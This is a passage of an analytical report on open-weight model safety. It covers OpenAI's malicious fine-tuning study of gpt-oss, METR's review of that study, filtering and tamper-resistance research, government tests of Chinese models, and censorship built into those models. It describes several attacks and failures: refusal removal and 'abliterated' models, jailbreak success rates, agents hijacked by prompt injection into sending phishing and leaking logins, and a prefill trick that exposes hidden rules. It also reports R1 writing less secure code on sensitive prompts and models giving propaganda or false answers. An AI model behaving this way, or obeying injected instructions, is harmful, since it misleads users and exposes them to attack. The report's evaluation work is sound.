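OpenAI's case therefore rested partly on a comparison with two models whose developers had reported no similar tests. Wallace and colleagues recognised that such comparisons can let risk build up, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

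The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion about added risk. But the comparison does not show which model would be most dangerous after equal fine-tuning effort, and a serious attacker would want to start with that model.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR, which published its own account, had seen an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers then met the researchers for what OpenAI's card describes as a one-hour question session.

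OpenAI wanted the review to produce only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole, or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, but it says its conclusions did not change.

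OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from reviewers. METR made 17 of the 22 and counts eight of those as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six most urgent points. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, reran all the models on it, and added training data closer to what the test measures.

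OpenAI explained why it had declined three other recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent:

- It did not apply a method that picks the best of several attempts to every test, because partial trials suggested little extra gain. This is the weakest of the three refusals, since repeated attempts are one of the cheapest things an attacker can try.
- It kept ProtocolQA among its criteria, although a reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
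- It did not measure how far an open model could fill in for closed models when they refuse. Its closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of the tests, so OpenAI expected to learn little.

In its sixth urgent point, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. ProtocolQA may have been decisive, because according to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time. The study shows that gpt-oss fell short of the experts on protocols, but not how close it came to "High".

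METR's account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the fine-tuning seriously and improved it in response to criticism. It is much weaker evidence that the model was safe to release, because METR was not asked to judge that.

### Whether others could do better later

OpenAI's study shows what one capable laboratory achieved in the summer of 2025. A weaker attacker at that time would probably not have done better, but a stronger or later one might, for several reasons that Wallace and colleagues list. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had improved results by letting a lead agent delegate to helpers. They also did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

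Better tools are especially relevant to hacking. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon, an attacker could benefit from any general advance in training agents, even one unrelated to hacking. The jump in exploit-writing ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can help.

OpenAI has reasonable replies to some of these doubts. Its researchers tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, including training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and none added more than four percentage points. They also argue that gpt-oss had already received so much general training that more was unlikely to change it much. These replies are fairly convincing for attackers in 2025, but less so for an attacker who can now use much stronger models as teachers and much better software for running agents.

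Repeated attempts can also make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, while one attacking a live hospital network would probably be detected long before the last attempt.

The study also leaves out some threat scenarios. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. The retrained model could be more capable than anything OpenAI tested.

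Attackers could also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This risk is plausible for gpt-oss because OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those it used for o3. A test of gpt-oss's own skills would not detect this risk.

### What the comparison with o3 still shows

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold. If the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, it should have been below the threshold too. o3 wasn't the best model available, but this reasoning doesn't require it to be. OpenAI had been treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology since July 2025.

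However, the fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been only slightly below the threshold. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. A modest improvement by someone else could therefore push it over, at least in biology.

More than a year later, the comparison is weak evidence of how much danger gpt-oss adds. Attackers can now download much stronger models, so they have less reason to spend a million dollars improving this one. Doubts about how capable others could make gpt-oss matter less for gpt-oss now, but they apply to every newer model whose developer wants to use the same method.

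A developer copying the method would have to choose the baseline carefully. A rule requiring only that the developer's model be weaker than the best closed model would now allow almost any model to be released, since OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking. A rule tied to o3 would be much stricter, and GLM-5.2 would almost certainly fail it even without fine-tuning, since on AISI's separate hacking tasks it matched a closed model rated "High".

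### Whether anyone else has done it

Casper and colleagues described gpt-oss as the only case they knew of, so others may exist. Of the later releases, Muse Glimmer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came with the most safety information, but none included results from malicious fine-tuning. Moonshot's unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro came closest, but the company had not tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Meta's promised evaluation report on Muse Spark Open could include malicious fine-tuning results.

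Expectations for worst-case testing are changing faster than developers' practice. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to open models so they can estimate the worst case, including the effects of adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want developers to run such tests before an open release and repeat any affected tests after an important change to the model's data, later training, design or tools. Their framework, which Z.ai staff helped write, appeared in November 2026, three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without reporting such a test.

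Few developers could copy OpenAI's whole study, but the first part, removing refusals, is much easier. It took only a little adjustment and accounted for much of the gain in biology. A smaller laboratory could remove refusals, give the model a web browser, and rerun the tests it already has.

### Filtering the training data

Malicious fine-tuning measures the worst case, and filtering the training data is one way to improve it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats before training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their two-stage filter worked as follows:

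1. Software searched every document for a list of specialist terms. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
2. A small language model read the rest and removed those that it judged to contain hazardous knowledge.

The stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document the search flagged. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats.

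O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

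This is the best published result for any safeguard that stays in the weights, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. The attacker in OpenAI's study could afford thousands of times as much. The safeguarded models were also far smaller than current open-weight flagships, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not practical help in a laboratory.

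Results for gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This comparison mainly tests the halving, which is a much weaker measure than removing a subject entirely, so it does not contradict O'Brien's result. But it shows that a card's mention of reduced biology data is little evidence that the model knows less.

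Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that an attacker supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, could prevent this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that if the text is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the added danger may be limited.

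A developer should report what it removed, how it checked the filter for mistakes, and how the model performed compared with one trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of this kind. The comparison is expensive for a very large model because it requires training a second one, but a developer could run it on smaller models first, as O'Brien's team did.

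### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to retrain. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), such a model can either keep refusing whatever the attacker does or become useless once someone removes the refusals. The second outcome is enough because an attacker wants a model that is both obedient and capable. In a realistic test, the attacker chooses the data, the training method and when to stop. The paper's subtitle indicates that existing defences erode when training continues.

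Some proposals avoid the problem by assuming the attacker has less control. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which the developer keeps a small, safety-critical part of the weights frozen or encrypted, and excludes attackers who delete or replace that part. Such a defence might suit a partly open release, but it has little bearing on an ordinary download like gpt-oss or Kimi K3, where users can change every weight.

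Attackers may not need to change the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people running their own copy of a model can instead alter the prompt or the model's internal signals, with far fewer resources. A model could therefore do well in a fine-tuning test and still be easy to misuse.

Independent tests give little reason for confidence in models' current safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) is a common set of attacks and measurements that adjusts each attack to the model under test. In August, University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported that the benchmark's developers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. This shows that refusals can be removed, but not how much damage each model could do afterwards, which OpenAI's study tried to determine.

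A more informative test of tamper resistance would score the model's dangerous capabilities at several attacker budgets, say $100, $10,000 and $1 million. Readers could then see at which budget the safeguards fail and how much more dangerous the model becomes when they do.

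## What outside evaluators found after release

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested several Chinese open-weight models and published hacking and safeguard results that the developers had left out. Most of these results appeared a month or more after the weights were released, and they cover only a few developers.

### DeepSeek's models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, including the open-weight gpt-oss. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured skill or security, though CAISI also tested for political narratives. On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

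The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In tests of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in simulation. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

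DeepSeek reported in Nature the same month that unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak prompts. This supports the jailbreak result, although the two tests used different questions and different versions of the model. A business that downloaded R1 in January 2025 had neither result for eight months.

CAISI's test of V4-Pro, DeepSeek's next flagship, covered capability and cost but not safeguards. The model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4-Pro did badly on them.

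V4-Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by more on a private test than on a public one. It scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, five points behind Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public test, or PortBench may require a skill that V4-Pro lacks. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so that figure was accurate even though DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks favored the model.

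V4-Pro's safeguards hardly impeded AISI's hacking tests in July 2026. The model occasionally refused requests, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions).

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as capability. It reports benchmark results on hacking, agent hijacking and safeguards, none of which Z.ai had published. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers.

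| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 single messages with an openly harmful purpose, tried with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Writing exploits | 10 multi-step tasks | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private set, scored for compliance and detail | Answered more than American models, less than other Chinese models |
| Agent hijacking | 31 public attacks, through email, calendars and documents | Never hijacked |

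GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds harmful, since it refused most of the openly malicious messages but helped with every exploit. The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against the model even though it would not help anyone.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. SK Telecom's Korean test of the earlier GLM-5.1 had far less favourable results, but most of its prompts built up to the request over several messages, whereas CAISI's hacking requests were single messages. A developer or evaluator could therefore report a reassuring result by leaving out long conversations.

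CAISI and AISI, the American and British institutes, both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. They used largely different tests, so their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one institute's methods.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, while Moonshot AI was offering it only as a hosted service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and the institutes ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted.

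ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the other test, AISI's simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further behind the American models than the step count suggests. Still, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack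 small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The joint assessment doesn't estimate K3's lag in months. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, interprets its results as showing a lag of about six months, and Webster says the consensus in Silicon Valley is that leading Chinese open models trail by the same amount. The lag looks shorter when measured by first successes. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the spring, was only the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks, and K3 completed one about three months later. But the best closed models succeeded more reliably, in six or seven attempts out of ten, which would matter to an attacker.

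K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. This is more worrying because the institutes tested a hosted version, which Moonshot could have protected with filters. Moonshot either had no filters for this kind of work or had filters that did not block it, and a downloaded copy would have no more protection.

K3 did much better in a popular ranking of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by the evaluator Arena. Making a good web page takes different skills from breaking into a browser, so both results can be right, and a high place in a general ranking is weak evidence about how dangerous a model is.

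In August, Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) compared Moonshot's hosted service with the released weights running on another company's servers. A small auditor can make this kind of comparison because the weights are public. But the hosted version had both a filter and step-by-step reasoning, and the other version had neither, so the filter alone may not explain any difference between them. DeepSeek's study of R1 better isolated the filter's effect by testing the same model with and without it.

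### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers more companies than the government institutes do. It tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in four risk areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

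Concordia runs existing benchmarks and gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each field, along with a Risk Index. The most concerning models combine high capability with low safety. The platform places a model on the "risk frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most models on that frontier were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

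In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index had risen over the previous year in every field:

| Field | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biology | 38% |
| Hacking | 31% |
| Chemistry | 17% |

The risks measured in hacking, biology and chemistry peaked early for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models, then declined. They stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, and 35% refused less than one-fifth.

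Concordia found that open and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed, and open models scored notably lower in biology. The comparison covers models as released, with their refusals intact.

The headlines of Concordia AI's 2026 reports show a less even trend. In May, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase could come from changes in how it measures risk.

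An index is more useful for following a trend than for deciding whether to install a particular model. A weak model with no safeguards and a strong model with good ones could get similar ratings, but removing the safeguards would make the strong one far more dangerous. The Capability Score is therefore worth checking separately when considering an open-weight model.

### How long the results took

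The table lists the main tests of individual models, and its last column shows whether evaluators used the published weights or the developer's hosted service. The date of AISI's study comes from *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), and the dates of CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment come from CAISI (2026).

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Results | Days | Access |
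|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Probably weights |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 125 | Probably weights |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | 40 | Probably weights |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Probably weights |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | Weights |
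| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | AISI | 17 July 2026 | 78 to 107 | Weights |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Weights |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | AISI | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Weights |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (hosted only) | AISI and CAISI | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hosted service |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (hosted only) | Agarwal | 10 August 2026 | 25 | Both |

CAISI has become much faster, but only the joint test of Kimi K3 produced results before the weights were due, and the margin was four days. This was possible because Moonshot offered hosted access first. If the aim is to influence the decision to release the weights, a staged release therefore helps outside testing more than open weights do. Moonshot still published the weights after the institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent hacking.

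The length of the stage also limits what evaluators can test. The institutes published their preliminary hacking results within a week, but CAISI needed 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to complete an assessment that also covered biology and safeguards. Moonshot's twelve days for K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's two weeks for GLM-5.3 would have been long enough for preliminary hacking tests but not for an assessment as broad as CAISI's.

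Results also go out of date quickly. Three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench. If Z.ai ran the test comparably, the best score for an open-weight model had risen by about two-thirds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had said it would test K3 on the same basis as the earlier models once K3's weights were released. By 25 November, AISI listed neither that follow-up nor any test of GLM-5.3 among its publications.

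### What the weights could not tell them

CAISI's private benchmarks partly make up for not knowing what a model was trained on, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. But they measure only what the model can do, so CAISI could establish that GLM-5.2 was good at hacking, not whether Z.ai had trained it to hack or the skill had emerged from general training.

CAISI showed that the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4-Pro were favourable, but it could not tell whether DeepSeek had run other benchmarks and left out the bad results. ASPI criticises the "opacity" of Chinese laboratories' internal safety testing, which publishing a model's weights does not reduce.

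**Worst-case fine-tuning.** OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be more dangerous, but neither CAISI nor AISI did this with a Chinese model. CAISI tested every model with its built-in refusals intact and describes its safeguards results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' skills, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. University of Waterloo researchers defeated open models' safeguards, which is only the first part of OpenAI's method.

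Governments could pay for the remaining tests. AISI already studies tampering in open-weight protein models. In October 2026, it found that removing hazardous training data protects these models, but the protection may not last if someone fine-tunes them. The same experiment on a leading Chinese language model would need far more computing power, and the results would still come after the model's release.

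**Reasons for release.** An outside test can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the developer knew this and released it anyway.

When a model gets stuck halfway through AISI's simulated attack, the institute can't always tell whether the model lacks hacking knowledge or loses track of long tasks. If it loses track, general advances in AI agents could make the model more dangerous, as with gpt-oss.

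### Which models get tested

All the models in the table come from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. This is a sensible use of a small staff, since the strongest model is likely to add the most risk. But this approach leaves out Alibaba's widely downloaded Qwen models. Concordia covers Qwen, along with MiniMax and Tencent's Hunyuan.

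The most capable model may have few users. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after release, had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same point. CAISI's evaluation of the Kimi model covered capability and censorship but not resistance to jailbreaks or hijacking. A small business is more likely to be running a compact Qwen model or a modified copy, which may have no outside safety results.

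The argument that outside evaluators can do the safety reporting is strongest for well-known models, whose developers can best afford to do it themselves. For the thousands of lesser-known models, the developer's model card may be the only safety information available. For these models, a short screening test by the developer would add more information than outsiders' right to run one.

### The evaluators' interests

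CAISI is part of the US government, and its results serve the government's interests. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main contact in the government, so its work affects DeepSeek's competitors.

Some of CAISI's methods also favour American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it switched off the American companies' filters when measuring capability but left them on when measuring safeguards. Each choice is reasonable, because the first shows what a model can do and the second shows what the public can use. But together they make the American models look as capable and as safe as possible, when no publicly available version is both. For someone downloading GLM-5.2, a fairer comparison would have been an American open-weight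 model without filters, such as gpt-oss, but CAISI listed none in its safeguards tests.

CAISI has published results favorable to a Chinese company. It found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models and called it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. AISI's agreement with CAISI on hacking is also reassuring, though Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together. ASPI considers AISI internationally renowned for its impartiality.

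Evidence from China is a better check. Concordia found that only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreak methods. CAICT also found that one unnamed Chinese model was much more prone to harmful answers when testers tried to induce them. Concordia has ties to Z.ai, but no obvious reason to exaggerate American companies' lead in safety. Its results also did not favor every American model, since it found a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for xAI's Grok.

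The evaluators agree less about how far behind the Chinese models are. CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind in general ability, while DeepSeek put its reasoning three to six months behind. Each estimate serves the interests of the organisation that made it. AISI's estimate of five months falls within DeepSeek's range, but it covers only hacking, so it doesn't show which of the general estimates is more accurate.

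## Political censorship that release documents do not mention

Several Chinese open-weight models refuse to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors, or answer with its official position, even when people run them on their own computers. Chinese law gives developers a reason to train this behaviour in, so they probably know about it, at least in general terms. However, most public information about it comes from outside researchers.

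### What the content rules require

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed 2026 study by Pan and Xu, reports that the internet regulator, the CAC, has checked how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in mid-2025, the CAC reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking such content. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the required filing, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

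The national standard for security assessments applies its 90% pass rate to the model's unfiltered answers, which gives companies a reason to train the model itself to comply instead of relying on a filter around the chatbot. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all run chatbots that must meet the rules, and maintaining a separate uncensored model for foreign users would be extra work.

### Telling trained behaviour from filters

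A refusal in a company's app could come from the model or from a filter. Researchers have several ways to tell which:

- They can run the downloaded weights without a filter. If the model still refuses, the behaviour is in the weights.
- They can watch how a hosted answer ends. Filters sometimes interrupt a model partway through. Pan and Xu found that some questions made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and erase the conversation.
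- They can compare models that share a base but had different later training. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero shows almost no official influence, while R1-0528 shows some of the most. This suggests that much of the behaviour comes from later training and not from the text the base model learned from.

The comparison of R1-Zero and R1-0528 comes from *Guided Intelligence*, a qualitative study by Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They tested models from ten companies, including models other developers had built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. The researchers asked a question three times if they doubted the first answer, so their results show what the models can do but not how often they do it.

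Colville and colleagues also asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions on Hugging Face and on Moonshot's international website. The Hugging Face version repeated the government's position on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The website gave balanced answers to some of these questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch, but cut off its answers to others and displayed a refusal. They think web access explains the balanced answers. A business that tried Kimi on the website before downloading it could therefore underestimate the censorship in the weights.

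To expose Qwen3's hidden reasoning, Colville and colleagues wrote the beginning of it, including a statement that the model needed to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China". The model continued with a list of rules, such as avoiding criticism, which the researchers took as evidence of its instructions. This method is less convincing than their others because a model that completes text could have invented plausible rules to fit the opening.

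### How much the models censor

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

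CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi K2 Thinking that December, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. When questioned in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

CAISI's published results do not support the claim in Just Security's 2026 opinion piece *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. When tested in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as the older R1-0528, and CAISI did not report a test of political narratives in its later assessments of DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. There is better evidence of a trend within DeepSeek's earlier releases, where China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* found that stock official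 answers became more common from one release to the next.

Pan and Xu measured refusals and false answers separately. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They put each question to most models in 100 separate conversations. These are the results in Chinese:

| Model | Year | Refusals | Completely inaccurate answers |
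|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT and Llama models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT only) |

BaiChuan refused most often, but DeepSeek gave the most false answers, which are harder for a user to notice than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek also refused to answer an ordinary travel question about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

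Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese training text were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Refusals fell in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive political questions, so a general weakness on politics does not explain their refusals. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves that regulation caused the censorship. They also tested the models through the companies' APIs, so some of DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate may come from a filter that the downloadable weights don't include.

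Filters might also explain why studies disagree about whether censorship varies by language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin from over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots. CAISI found large differences between languages when it tested models. A company can apply the same filter in every language, while training may affect some languages more than others.

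The influence can extend beyond Chinese politics. CEPA reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's answers about Estonia's security concealed important information and contained Chinese propaganda.

### Less secure code

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. This could affect even a business that never asks its model about politics, because a coding request might mention a customer in Tibet.

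The figure is the largest increase, not the average, and it is relative, so it does not show how often R1 wrote insecure code. The result applies to R1 and may not hold for later DeepSeek models or for Qwen, Kimi and GLM. It also does not show that DeepSeek sabotaged the code deliberately, since training a model to react to certain words could also affect unrelated work. A developer could test for this effect by giving a model the same programming task with and without a sensitive term, then comparing the rate of flaws over many attempts.

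### Removing the censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer questions it had refused and published the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. Other developers altered DeepSeek models to stop them from refusing and released these as "abliterated" versions. Stopping refusals is easier than correcting the answers, and Colville and colleagues found that every retrained or "de-censored" model they examined retained some of the official messaging. They also cite cases where censorship returned after someone compressed a retrained model to fit on smaller hardware. A business should therefore test the exact copy it plans to use.

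Many developers who build on Chinese models do not try to remove the censorship, or may not know it is there. Abeja, a listed Japanese company with government grants, built its own model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked that model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer included a statement that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, uses DeepSeek V3. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about Taiwan's history as "its own country", but when the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", the answer described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China.

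A Ugandan chatbot based on Qwen3 repeated Beijing's narratives and softened criticism of Uganda's government, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Users may be unable to trace such answers to their source, because the permissive licences of many Chinese models do not require developers to name the base model.

Distillation may be less likely to pass the behaviour on. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to V4 Flash, there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but according to the new model, the evidence showed that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of similar questions, one about China and the other about something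 else, and found that the censorship had not carried over.

This result is encouraging for companies that distil Chinese models, but CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. CTGT had designed the new model for financial work, so the training examples may have contained little politics. Abeja and NurAI differ because their developers started from the Chinese weights themselves.

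### Western models and public laws

Western models have undisclosed political leanings too. Meta's independent Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, including at least one from DeepSeek, by asking them for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer ones, according to *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. In one refusal, it warned that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the testers were in Australia.

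Chinese state media can also influence American models through their training data. A study in Nature compared models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese 88% of the time, and GPT-4o 84% of the time. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, and it gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. These percentages measure which of two answers was more favourable, so Claude's 88% can't be compared with the 36% of Pan and Xu's questions that DeepSeek refused.

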